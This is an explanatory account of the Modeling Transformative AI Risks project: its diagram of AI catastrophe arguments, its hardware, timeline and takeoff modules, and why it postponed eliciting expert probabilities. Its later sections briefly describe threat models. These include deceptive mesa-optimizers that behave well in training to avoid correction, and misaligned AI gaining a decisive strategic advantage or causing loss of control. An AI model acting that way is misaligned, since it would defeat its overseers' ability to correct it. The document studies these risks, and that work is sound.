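# How the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned and gathered expert inputs

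## What the project set out to build, 2019–2021

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to draw the arguments about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence as one diagram, and then to turn that diagram into a model that computes probabilities. Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. People who expect such systems to be dangerous give different reasons, and their critics dispute different steps of the reasoning, so two researchers can both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent but disagree about most of the reasoning behind it. MTAIR's members wanted to lay out the steps, show which of them depend on which, and collect expert judgments on them. They presented the diagram in eight posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, beginning in August 2021. *Modeling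 Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, a summary report, followed in 2022.

Barrett and Baum (2016) presented a forerunner of the idea in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They took the structure of their diagram from the published literature and left its probabilities blank because they judged many of them too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

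### The 2019 hypothesis map

MTAIR's direct starting point was a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, who was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI announced the work in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). The post itself, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), discussed fifteen contested hypotheses about how to get AI systems to do what their overseers intend. Cottier and Shah wanted to identify the cruxes, meaning the disagreements that lead people to favour one argument about AI risk over another.

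Each hypothesis is a box containing a question. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks) will behave like a single goal-directed agent. Another is whether present machine-learning techniques will scale up to human-level ability. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from the boxes to the scenarios and research approaches that each answer favours. "Defer" is for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet, as some researchers think about the question of agents. Someone who answers that question with a firm yes has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof of safety before anyone switches such a system on.

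The map was informal by design. Cottier and Shah told readers to treat the arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations" and not to follow them blindly, since a reader might disagree with the reasoning written beside them. They left out premises that hardly anyone in their field disputed. Commenters on their post pointed out that the map also had nothing explicit on when AGI might arrive and nothing on deliberate misuse. Cottier replied that the scope partly reflected personal interest, and that people he knew were working on deeper treatments of timelines, discontinuities and paths to AGI. All of these subjects later appeared in MTAIR's diagram, and Cottier joined its team.

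Another exchange in those comments shows how far the map was from a model that could take numbers. Asked about a missing connection, Cottier said that it was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 a different reader, who had begun to rebuild the map in a belief-network program to attach probabilities, reported other arrows that seemed to be missing, such as one from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs". Leaving out a weak arrow makes little difference in a drawing meant to help people talk, but it is a substantive assumption in a model that computes probabilities.

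MTAIR added hypotheses, debates and newer research to the map. It also set out to replace the soft arrows with relationships that software could calculate, which made the notation more important.

### How to read the diagram

The team drew its large model as an influence diagram in Analytica, a commercial program for building quantitative decision models. In an influence diagram, arrows between uncertain quantities show which ones inform the estimates of others. A smaller model followed in 2023.

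| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Oval or rounded rectangle with a thin outline | A variable node: one hypothesis, crux or quantity |
| Rounded rectangle with a thick outline | A module: a part of the diagram with its own nodes and arrows inside |
| Small square | A logical AND, OR or NOT that combines the nodes leading into it |
| Arrow from A to B | Information about A changes the estimate of B |
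| Loose arrowhead at the edge of a node | A link to or from a node elsewhere in the model |
| Node name in italics | An alias: a copy of a node that lives in another module |

Colours group related nodes and have no formal meaning. Modules make a large model easier to read, because a reader can stay at the top level or open one box at a time. Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *Analytica*, illustrate the method with a model of air pollution in North America that holds more than 1,500 variables in 190 modules. Its builders could base each module on a detailed analysis of the science, and in some cases on results from more complex simulations. Much of what MTAIR wanted to represent has no comparable body of results, so the project had to rely more on expert judgment.

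Some of the arrows stand for causes, and others show that a person's view of one thing can reasonably affect their estimate of another. For example, one module of the large model holds analogies, such as the evolution of human intelligence, that researchers use when they argue about how quickly AI might improve. Human evolution will not cause a jump in AI capabilities, but a person's interpretation of it can reasonably change their estimate of how likely a jump is, so an arrow belongs there. Morgan and Henrion make the same distinction for influence diagrams in general, though they say that asking about possible causes is a good way to find out where the arrows should go.

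They also point out that omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from A to B means only that B may depend on A, while omitting it asserts conditional independence, meaning that A adds nothing to the estimate of B once the values of the nodes that do point to B are known.

The arrows never form a loop, so the program can calculate each node after the nodes that feed it. (Analytica sometimes shows a double-headed arrow between two modules, but that is a side effect of alias nodes.) The model has to represent feedback, such as AI systems that speed up AI research, in another way, for instance as a growth rate inside a node or as separate nodes for an earlier and a later stage.

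### From judgments to a probability

Someone has to supply the numbers for a drawing of this kind. Morgan and Henrion describe two ways to do so: fitting a probability distribution to data, or eliciting one from experts. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgments, often probabilities, from people who know the subject. For a node that depends on others, the expert has to give conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of the node given each possible state of the nodes that feed it.

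Two nodes are enough to show the arithmetic, here with invented figures. Let A be the claim that computing hardware keeps improving at its past rate, and let B be the claim that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, roughly, machines able to do almost all economically relevant information work) exists by 2050. An arrow runs from A to B. An expert gives A a probability of 0.6. She then says that B has a probability of 0.5 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The overall probability of B weighs the two cases by how likely each is:

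P(B) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

A Monte Carlo calculation reaches the same answer by random sampling. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts A as true if the number is below 0.6. It then draws a second number and counts B as true if that number is below 0.5 when A is true, or below 0.2 when A is false. After 10,000 rounds, B will have been true in about 38 percent of them, give or take half a percentage point. This method is unnecessary with two nodes. With dozens of nodes, some of which hold dates or growth rates instead of a yes or no, the exact sum becomes unwieldy, but random draws still work. The logical squares are also simple to calculate, because in each round an AND square is true only if everything leading into it is true.

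The project planned to run such calculations on the views of selected experts or on a weighted average of many experts' views. The result of averaging depends on whether it comes before or after running the model. Suppose a second expert gives A a probability of only 0.3, but thinks that B has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. This expert's overall probability for B is 0.34. Averaging the two experts' final answers gives 0.36. Averaging their answers at each node and then running the model gives about 0.40, which is higher than either expert's own probability for B.

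In an online discussion, *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (Johnston, 2021), David Johnston took MTAIR to be building a large Bayesian network, the standard tool for linking conditional probabilities, and asked how that compared with other approaches. David Manheim, one of MTAIR's leaders, replied with reasons for not using one. The first was that experts would have to supply so many numbers. In the usual form of such a network, each node has a fixed set of levels, and its conditional probability table needs one number for every combination of its own levels with those of its inputs. A node with three levels and four three-level inputs needs 3 × 3⁴ = 243 numbers. Manheim also said that the network requires firm claims of conditional independence, and that if one of them fails, the builders must redo large parts of the network. He added that most of the software displays clusters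 of nodes poorly, and that he knew of none that lets a team leave parts undefined until later.

Analytica allows a formula in place of a table, and its nodes can hold any real number. Manheim acknowledged that the choice also owed much to a shortage of good alternatives, his own familiarity with the program, and the goodwill of the company that makes it. One drawback is that Analytica does not by itself work backwards from evidence, as a Bayesian network can, because it calculates in the direction of the arrows. In the first expert's example, a Bayesian network would raise the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.79 if B were found to be true.

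Johnston was not fully convinced. He had understood that the team would eventually add conditional probabilities to its graph, which he thought would make it a Bayesian network. Manheim replied that nodes in Analytica need not be conditionally independent. Johnston seems to be right mathematically. If a diagram has no loops and each node has a distribution given its inputs, missing arrows imply independence, whichever program is used to draw the diagram. Manheim's practical point still holds, since one formula with two or three parameters can replace hundreds of table entries. But someone has to choose the formula, and experts may disagree about that choice.

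### A map first, numbers later

The team divided the work into two parts. The first was a qualitative map of hypotheses and disagreements, which it built mainly from a literature review and its members' own understanding, with comments from outside researchers. The second was to make the map quantitative with values elicited from experts. In August 2021 the first part was still under way and the second was largely at the planning stage, for reasons the team explained in its last post.

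At the top level, the map runs roughly from left to right. The inputs to AI progress are on the left, and include hardware, neuroscience, the requirements for building HLMI, competition to build it, and the module of analogies. The middle covers the routes to HLMI, how fast capabilities might take off afterwards, and the possibility that a trained system pursues goals of its own (mesa-optimization). Safety research feeds in from above, and can help either by aligning a system ahead of time or by letting people correct its course as they go. The failures are at the lower right.

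Two of the failure modules were to produce the model's main results. "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" covers cases in which a single system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of Control" covers gradual failures, including those in which nobody gains such an advantage. A finished model would also produce intermediate estimates of when HLMI arrives and how fast takeoff goes. Users could use it to estimate the probability of transformative AI by a given date, of a particular catastrophe, or of a particular safety approach preventing one.

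Users could replace any value with their own and see how the results changed, rather than taking the experts' figures on trust. The team thought the exercise was worthwhile even for people who rejected the outputs, because they could still use the model to compare decisions. It gave the example of a funder considering an investment in an alignment strategy, who might want to know how the payoff changes if hardware progress speeds up or if more of the risk comes from near-term failures.

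Disagreement about the structure was harder to accommodate than disagreement about a number. Whether HLMI will act as an agent bears on whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. Whether either is feasible is a separate dispute, which bears in turn on how fast takeoff could be and so on the chance of catastrophe. Experts can quarrel with any of those links as well as with the probabilities, and the team expected readers to do so. David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the page that introduces the posts, described feedback from the community as "a form of expert engagement / elicitation". This was elicitation in a loose sense. Comments can show that a node or an arrow is missing, but they do not fill a probability table. They were also unevenly spread: the forum's listing shows 26 comments on the eight posts, 19 of them on just two, and none on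 the post about elicitation. (The posts ran on the sister site LessWrong as well.)

### The team and its money

The project began under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", with one year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Aryeh Englander of APL, Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Manheim led it. The original APL group had seven members, and nine more people took part from outside the laboratory, at first as volunteers.

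After that, the funding came from several sources. Englander continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, and Eth's institute paid for his time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds work on risks to humanity's long-term future, supported the other outside members. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $80,000 to Manheim for "building understanding of the structure of risks from AI to inform prioritization". In the same round, the fund paid $60,000 for one researcher to work independently for a year, so Manheim's grant was worth little more than a year of one person's time. A formal elicitation with outside experts across many nodes would have left less of that time for finishing the map.

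The software was a smaller obstacle to users entering their own values. The free version of Analytica ran on Windows and could open the full model, but editing a model of that size required an expensive licence. The team offered to help people who wanted to edit individual parts.

One of the fund's managers published doubts about a grant to a large team studying the arguments about risk from AGI and superintelligence, a description that fits this grant better than any other on the list. He thought the people were promising but found the proposal "quite high-level and vague", and he was especially hesitant about an unfocused plan for such a large group. His best guess was that the grant would give a number of promising researchers more time to think about AI risk in a relatively unconstrained way.

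## How the nodes and their inputs were defined

The team's posts from August to December 2021 show how it turned a broad plan into particular nodes. The team worked through one subject at a time. It read the published arguments, picked out the claims people disagreed on, and drew arrows to each claim from the considerations cited for or against it. Much of this literature was blog posts and online debates. The module on analogies draws heavily on a long dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to improve abruptly, and the economist Robin Hanson, who does not. The module on mesa-optimization follows one paper and its companion posts, and the team said it had considered other perspectives but had not represented them explicitly.

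*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* mentions "engagement with experts", which appears in the posts mostly as draft feedback from a few outside researchers, including Rohin Shah, and comments from readers. The fourth post, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, asked readers where the model failed to capture their views or left out an uncertainty they considered important.

Some comments were about the wording of a single node. One reader pointed out that "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" could refer to today's machine-learning algorithms, to whatever algorithms HLMI will use, or to all such algorithms. Someone who thinks today's methods are a dead end but expects a later insight to allow progress would answer no on the first reading and yes on the second.

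### The definition of HLMI

Nearly every module refers to HLMI, so its definition affects most of the numbers in the model. The team defined it as machines that can, individually or collectively, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do, or can learn to do it quickly compared with humans. A collection of specialised systems would therefore count even if no single system could do everything, as would a system that lacks a skill at first but learns it quickly. The definition is still demanding, because managers, scientists and company founders also do information-processing work, and they must handle unpredictable physical and social situations.

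The team avoided "artificial general intelligence", "human-level machine intelligence" and "transformative AI" because people often take these terms to include assumptions about intelligence or advanced AI that not everyone accepts. One such assumption, that "general intelligence" is a coherent concept, is a disputed node in the model. Someone who rejects the concept can still estimate when machines will be able to do most work. "Transformative AI" also usually refers to the size of the effect on society, and the model treats the economic effect of HLMI as a separate question. The chosen definition is still imprecise, so two experts could give different dates simply because one reads "almost all" as 90 percent of tasks and the other as 99 percent.

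### Available compute

"Compute" is the field's word for the amount of calculation that a computer or a project can carry out. The hardware module estimates how much of it a project to build HLMI could afford in a given year:

available compute = project budget ÷ cost per unit of compute

Both quantities change over time, and forecasting them takes a number of separate judgments.

| Judgment | Form of the answer |
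|---|---|
| Growth of compute per dollar while the present chip trend lasts | A yearly rate |
| When that trend ends | A year |
| Growth of compute per dollar afterwards | A yearly rate |
| Whether the later growth stops | A chance for each year |
| Whether reversible computing can get around a physical limit on efficiency | Yes or no |
| How long the recent steep rise in compute for the largest AI projects continues | A number of years |
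| Growth of the world economy | A yearly rate |
| Whether companies race to build HLMI | Yes or no |
| Whether a government starts a large HLMI project | Yes or no |

The present chip trend is Moore's law in the loose sense of roughly exponential improvement from packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips. Some forecasters expect three-dimensional chips, optical computing or other new hardware to match or exceed that pace once this trend ends, while others expect progress to slow sharply or stop. The physical limit in the table is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing might avoid this limit by not erasing bits.

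The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project to date. It follows the recent trend until that trend ends, then grows with the world economy. If companies race, the budget grows to a share of world output similar to what technology firms spend on research and development. If a government takes on the project, the budget grows to about 1 percent of the richest country's output, which the team considered in line with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The 1 percent figure is also a judgment, although the team presented it as an assumption rather than as a question for experts.

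An example with invented figures shows how much the end of the chip trend can affect available compute. Suppose the budget grows 3 percent a year for ten years, which multiplies it by 1.34. If compute per dollar grows 30 percent a year throughout, it ends up 13.8 times higher, and available compute rises about 18.5-fold (1.34 × 13.8). If that growth slows to 5 percent a year after the first five years, compute per dollar ends up 4.7 times higher, and available compute rises about 6.4-fold.

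The gap widens if HLMI needs more compute. If it needs 100 times what a project can afford today, and the same growth rates continue, the first case reaches that level in about 16 years and the second in about 45. A large enough budget could make up for this, since spending 100 times as much increases compute by as much as 17 or 18 years of 30 percent annual growth in compute per dollar.

One member of the team nevertheless doubted that the end of Moore's law was a crux for many people. He invited comments from anyone who would expect AGI by 2035 if the trend continued, but who expected AGI around 2050 because they thought the trend would end before 2030. Someone replied that few people would state such a view outright, but that some do expect growth to fall to less than a fifth of its former rate. If hardware is the bottleneck, a few years' difference in when that happens could have a large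 effect. The first commenter also expected experts to have more complicated models of hardware than "Moore's law through year X". Such an expert would have to reduce a detailed view to a date and two growth rates.

The team listed several things that the module leaves out. It cannot represent that specialised chips might help one route to HLMI more than another, or that different successors to today's chips might improve at different speeds. It omits quantum computing. Budgets never fall, because the team expected them to recover from any cuts before HLMI arrived. The most important omission is probably feedback. Heavier spending on hardware could lower its cost through larger production runs, or raise it by increasing demand, and AI systems short of HLMI could speed up the growth of the economy that pays for them. The module's diagram has no loops, so it leaves out these effects, and the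 growth rates in the example above stay fixed regardless of the other quantities.

### When HLMI arrives

The timeline module combines three ways of forecasting HLMI: examining particular routes to it, comparing it with past technological projects and economic transitions, and extrapolating from progress in AI and automation.

The team distinguished six routes:

- evolutionary algorithms, which search for good programs by repeated variation and selection
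- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- hybrids of statistical learning and symbolic reasoning
- designs that draw on cognitive science
- simulation of a whole brain
- "neuromorphic" systems, which borrow low-level mechanisms from the brain without copying its overall structure

A seventh category covers methods that nobody has proposed yet. Each named route generally succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. Suppose deep learning has enough hardware in 2035 and suitable data in 2045, while brain simulation has the hardware in 2040 but the necessary neuroscience only in 2070. The routes succeed in 2045 and 2070, so HLMI arrives in 2045.

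For the hardware date, someone has to estimate how much compute it takes to train an HLMI. The team used five "anchors", or estimates by analogy, four of them adapted from a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The simplest is the human lifetime anchor:

86 billion neurons × compute per neuron per year × 18 years × a correction for what evolution has built into a newborn

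Other anchors start from the compute that evolution used, the size of the human genome, the size of a neural network comparable to the brain, and how quickly current systems improve on benchmarks as compute increases. The team planned to put a lognormal distribution around each anchor, which suits an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. For deep learning, the user also has to decide how much weight to give each anchor.

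Experts have to express broad opinions about deep learning through these inputs. Someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after it matches the compute of a human brain would put most of the weight on the lifetime anchor and answer no to the "hard paths hypothesis", the claim that few environments select straightforwardly for general intelligence. Someone who thinks deep learning cannot reach HLMI could answer that question with a strong yes, or could put most of the weight on the evolutionary anchor and add a very large factor to account for evolution's luck. These two options lead to a similar conclusion about deep learning, but they affect other parts of the model differently because the hard paths hypothesis also bears on how many breakthroughs remain.

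The team had less to say about software. For the hybrid and cognitive-science routes, it said it did not know how to model success and asked readers for suggestions. In the meantime, it relied heavily on a general question that recurs throughout the model: how hard is it to make a system near the level of HLMI slightly more intelligent?

The module of analogies addresses that question with evidence from human evolution, human culture, the history of AI, current machine learning and the brain. It combines the evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method for updating the probability of a hypothesis on several pieces of evidence. Take the claim that the human neocortex has the same basic structure throughout, which would suggest a simple underlying algorithm. Suppose an expert starts with a probability of 0.5 that improvements are easy. She thinks the claim would have a probability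 of 0.8 if they are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. Learning that the claim is true then raises her probability of easy improvements to 0.67. If she thought that the neocortex had no bearing on machines, she would give the same figure in both cases, and her estimate would stay at 0.5. (These figures are invented.)

The team chose this method because it separates judgments about the evidence from judgments about its relevance to AI. Neuroscientists can assess whether the neocortex is uniform, but how that bears on AI is much less certain. However, the method assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, which is doubtful for some of them. A uniform neocortex and a small genome both suggest that the brain has a simple design, so treating them as independent could count the same consideration twice.

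For the category of unknown methods, the team estimated a chance of about 9 percent a year that someone will develop another method, based on its count of six proposed in the 65 years since 1956. It acknowledged that counting differently could change the number of methods, but generally by less than a factor of two. It left the chance that a new method would then lead to HLMI for further discussion and elicitation.

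#### Two opposite biases

Taking the earliest date across routes tends to make the forecast too early, because the earliest estimate is likely to be one that erred on the early side. Taking the last requirement within each route has the opposite effect, since the latest estimate is likely to have erred on the late side. The team noted both biases, said it did not know which was larger, and corrected for neither.

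The balance between the early and late biases depends partly on the number of routes. As an invented example, suppose every requirement of every route will be ready in 2050, but each estimate is independently either 2040 or 2060, with equal probability. With two routes that have one requirement each, the forecast averages 2045. With one route that has two requirements, it averages 2055. With two requirements per route, two routes give an average of about 2051, so the biases nearly cancel, and six routes give an average of about 2044. The team's model has six named routes, which seems to favour the early bias, but some of them have more than two requirements. The errors are also far from independent, because all the routes use the same forecast of available compute and several share an anchor. Shared errors weaken both biases.

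#### Forecasts from history and trends

The comparison with past developments uses a simplified version of a method by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. It requires a list of comparable projects, the number of years people seriously pursued each, and a judgment about which succeeded. The team's illustration used nuclear energy (8 years), the internet (30 years) and a cure for cancer (50 years without success). Two successes in 88 years give a starting chance of success of about 2.3 percent a year.

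That chance should fall as the years go by without success, since a long failure suggests that the problem is hard. The team planned to use the formula

P = 1 / (Y + m)

where P is the chance of HLMI in a given year, Y is the number of years people have pursued it without success, and m is a constant chosen to fit the starting chance. In the illustration m is 44, which makes success about as likely as not within the first 44 years. If the pursuit of HLMI began in 1956, then Y is 66 in 2022 and the chance for that year is 1/110, or about 0.9 percent. Comparing HLMI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions instead gives about 0.3 percent. The team called its own example dubious, and people can dispute every entry in it, including when a project began and whether it succeeded.

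Extrapolation requires knowing how fast AI is automating work, how fast its different subfields are progressing, and whether each is speeding up. It also requires a threshold for how many subfields must reach human level before AI counts as HLMI. If all of them must, one pessimistic group of researchers can delay the forecast by decades, but if only half must, the forecast may be for something short of HLMI.

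A yes-or-no input sets whether hardware progress is the main driver of better algorithms. If it is, these calculations count doublings of compute instead of years, so a slowdown in hardware delays HLMI by much more. The user then weights the three methods, based partly on evidence about how well such methods have predicted other technologies. Finally, users who think AI would already be disrupting the economy more if HLMI were close can reduce the probability of very early dates.

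The weighting causes a problem for later modules, which need the type of HLMI because a simulated brain and a trained neural network raise different safety problems. Each run of the Monte Carlo calculation uses a randomly chosen forecasting method, and only the method based on particular routes gives a type as well as a date. The team had no solution for runs that used another method, and asked readers for ideas.

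### Takeoff

The takeoff modules cover what happens once HLMI exists. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* has four outputs: three yes-or-no claims and a rate of economic growth. The post illustrates them with the views of Yudkowsky, Hanson, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and an unnamed sceptic. The team based these entries on its reading of public statements rather than on elicited answers.

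| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI that improves AI lead to explosive growth in capability? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a sudden jump around HLMI without such self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast does the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
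| Do many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An explosion through better software requires three conditions. Improvements must not become harder at a rapidly growing rate, intelligence must have no ceiling just above the human level, and the main bottleneck must be intelligence itself, not something like slow physical experiments. An explosion could also come through hardware, if HLMI systems design better hardware, which runs more HLMI systems, which design still better hardware. The team acknowledged that software and hardware together might produce an explosion when neither could alone, and that the model could not represent this.

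If there is no explosion, the economy moves to a new steady rate of growth. Past transitions alone would suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks, which the team planned to adjust for how hard it is to improve intelligence further. By doubling time, the team meant the rate after HLMI has matured as a technology and before growth reaches physical limits. The team also said this part needed more detail on regulation and slow political processes, which could delay growth even if AI kept improving quickly.

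Whether there is a sudden jump depends partly on whether hardware or software is the last piece needed. If it is software, the last step may work like a missing gear. For example, a brain simulation that is 99 percent complete probably has far less than 99 percent of the abilities of a finished one. Otherwise, a jump depends on whether "few", an "intermediate" number or a "huge number" of breakthroughs remain, because the last of a few equal steps is larger than the last of a hundred.

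The team had not settled what counts as a fundamental breakthrough. Its provisional plan defined "few" as up to two new paradigms and up to nine smaller breakthroughs, and "intermediate" as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs. The post cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who identified four remaining conceptual breakthroughs. These would count as "few" if they are smaller breakthroughs and "intermediate" if they are paradigms. The team thought Russell's breakthroughs were more fundamental than its own smaller ones, and that each might represent a series of those.

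"Capability" causes a similar problem. The takeoff modules treat intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, which the team called a simplification. The team gave the example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent with more compute. This continues the existing trend on the test, but if the smaller model can write news articles and the larger one can run a company, their economic value differs enormously. The team wanted the node to refer to economic value, though nearly all the available evidence comes from tests. A related question is whether a system with slightly too little compute would be much weaker than HLMI. The project's model used a fixed probability of this for each type of HLMI.

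### Learned optimization, safety research and failure

The later posts, from October to December 2021, cover the parts of the model that lead to catastrophe. Most of their nodes are yes-or-no claims, but some are dates, ratios or multipliers.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the intended one. The team's example is a program trained to find the exits of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. It may learn to look for red doors instead of exits. For HLMI to fail in this way, four things must all be true:

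1. The HLMI contains such an optimizer.
2. Its goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is dangerous.
4. Nobody stops the system's deployment.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of failure would be about 0.14. Some of the nodes behind these steps need harder comparisons. One is the number of ways to end up with a deceptive system, which behaves well in training only to avoid correction, divided by the number of ways to end up with one that accepts correction. Another type of node is a multiplier for how much safety research reduces a danger. The team allowed that research on seeing inside AI systems might be harmful, since a deceptive system could exploit flaws in the tools.

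The model represents safety research mainly by comparing the year a research programme succeeds with the year HLMI arrives. The team's fullest example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which people work with AI assistants on tasks too hard for people alone, train a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeat. In the model, this programme succeeds only if the research finishes in time, the method can compete with less safe ones on cost and ability, and any system that perfectly met its training objective would be trying to do what its overseers want.

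The team said that this part was much less developed than the rest, often because researchers' accounts did not explain how their work would reduce risk. The team was also unsure how to represent partial success, or one programme helping another. Research on the design of highly reliable agents had only a simple placeholder, because people disagreed about what the dispute over its value was. Several other programmes were missing, as was the possibility that humanity coordinates never to build HLMI.

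To show what it needed, the team described an imaginary programme with a 5 percent chance of producing a workable procedure within five years and a 10 percent chance within twenty. More resources would raise those chances to 20 and 30 percent. One researcher answered with a real agenda, on the safety of AI that works like the human brain, but gave no percentages. The researcher wrote that the value of this work depended mostly on whether the path to HLMI led to brain-like algorithms, and less on the date. A member of the team agreed that calendar time is often not the most useful measure.

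The final modules contain the failures, which the team defined as points after which catastrophe is very likely. Their main inputs are yes-or-no claims, such as whether HLMI is misaligned, whether it seeks influence, and whether governments and other institutions can stop a project from gaining overwhelming power. For one route to such power, in which a project grows until it accounts for more than half of world output, the inputs are numbers for the project's starting size, growth rate and lead over competitors. In an invented example, a project that starts at 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every month would need about ten months if the rest of the economy stood still, so a lead of a year would be enough but six months would not. The team treated half of world output as an upper bound on what a project would need, because political leaders have taken over countries through manipulation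 with far fewer resources.

The team considered the logic of these last modules too binary. The modules include no intermediate outcomes, no recovery from a temporary loss of control, and no scenario in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. The module on whether HLMI will behave like an agent, a question carried over from the 2019 map, was still unfinished, and the posts did not cover it.

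## Why the project postponed asking for probabilities

In its last post of 2021, the team described the usual way to turn a diagram into a forecast. The model's builders ask experts whether its structure is right and revise it until it represents their views. The experts then give a probability distribution for each uncertain node. The builders perhaps average the answers at each node, then use a Monte Carlo calculation to get probabilities for the outcomes. The team thought this could work where people agree on what the uncertainties are and how they relate, but it did not think people agreed on this about the future of AI. It therefore put off asking for probabilities until it better understood what the experts disagreed about.

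Risk analysts have refined the ordinary procedure since the 1970s, notably in the nuclear industry. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) sets out the usual steps for quantities that depend on one another. An analyst defines the variables, chooses the form of the questions, tries them out, and trains the experts, who may know their subject well but have little practice with probabilities. The experts explain how they think the variables relate before they give numbers for those relationships. The analyst then combines the answers and shows the experts the result. MTAIR followed standard practice in starting with concepts, but the team doubted whether AI researchers could get from discussing concepts to a single diagram that they could all put numbers on.

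### Disputed terms, structure and outcomes

An expert's probability is useful only if the expert and the interviewer have the same claim in mind. The team gave the example of asking "will mesa-optimizers emerge". Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a mesa-optimizer, so one could answer 80 percent and another 20 percent without disagreeing about what future systems will be like. The team also expected the unclear term to prevent people who were not already concerned about mesa-optimizers from giving a useful answer, which would bias the results towards the views of those who were.

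The team had already written a careful definition of HLMI, which solves part of this problem. But a more precise definition does not help if respondents dispute whether the concept is valid. The team pointed out that asking when HLMI will arrive is also unhelpful in that case.

Other disagreements are about a model's structure. The team contrasted them with disagreements about quantities, such as when one person is 50 percent confident of superintelligence by 2030 and another is 90 percent confident that it will not exist before 2050. A model can represent both of those views as different values of one node. This is harder when one person expects AI to be aligned by default and another thinks that hardly any possible AI system is aligned, because they may not agree on which nodes matter. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly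 puts emerging technologies at the bottom of a ladder of predictability because experts disagree about the causal mechanisms as well as the probabilities.

A project can ask for probabilities without an agreed model structure. Werner and colleagues relay advice to elicit a separate structure from each expert when less confident members of a group might otherwise go unheard. Each expert would then give probabilities for their own model, and the team could compare the results. This would preserve the disagreements that MTAIR wanted to study, but the team would have to build and explain several large models instead of one.

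The last difficulty is that nobody can soon check the answers to most of MTAIR's questions. Many forecasting projects, by contrast, ask about near-future events, so their organisers eventually learn who was right. The team said it wanted to understand the debates rather than settle them, and did not intend to elicit a "correct" answer to questions that rest on disputed assumptions.

A study of Dutch rainfall that Werner and colleagues describe shows what analysts lose when they cannot check experts' answers. Eight experts judged how closely the amount of rain is related to its duration. For Rotterdam, the actual rank correlation (a measure of association from −1 to 1) was 0.62. The experts' answers to a question about extreme rain implied a correlation of only 0.26 when the analysts weighted the experts equally, and 0.58 when they gave more weight to the more accurate experts. The analysts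 appear to have used the same rainfall records to weight the experts and to judge the outcome, which makes the 0.58 look better than it should, but without records they could not have weighted the experts by accuracy. Short-term questions about AI might serve as a substitute test, but skill at one type of question may not carry over to another. The rainfall experts who were best at estimating single quantities were not necessarily the best at judging how two quantities are related.

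Still, analysts have used expert judgment on unprecedented events before. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used it to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents at a time when, according to Werner and colleagues, nobody had yet observed an accident at a nuclear plant. Many people were sceptical of the method until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the study's results look prescient.

Postponement also does little to make predictions easier to check, since a prediction for 2050 is as hard to verify after a year of conceptual interviews as before them. Disputes about terms and structure are good reasons to ask conceptual questions first, but the lack of feedback is a reason to be modest about the numbers whenever the team collects them. The team accepted that it would eventually need some probabilities. It argued that anyone who makes a decision about AI risk already relies on implicit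 ones, and that making them explicit lets other people examine the assumptions.

### How many numbers an expert would have to give

The team's post did not discuss the number of questions, although Manheim gave it elsewhere as a reason for not using a Bayesian network. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the general formula for a node with a fixed set of states:

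numbers needed = (product of the numbers of states of its inputs) × (its own number of states − 1)

The formula subtracts one because the probabilities for each combination of inputs add up to 1, so the last one can be calculated from the rest. Manheim's figure of 243 for a three-level node with four three-level inputs includes every entry in the table, but an expert would have to supply only 162.

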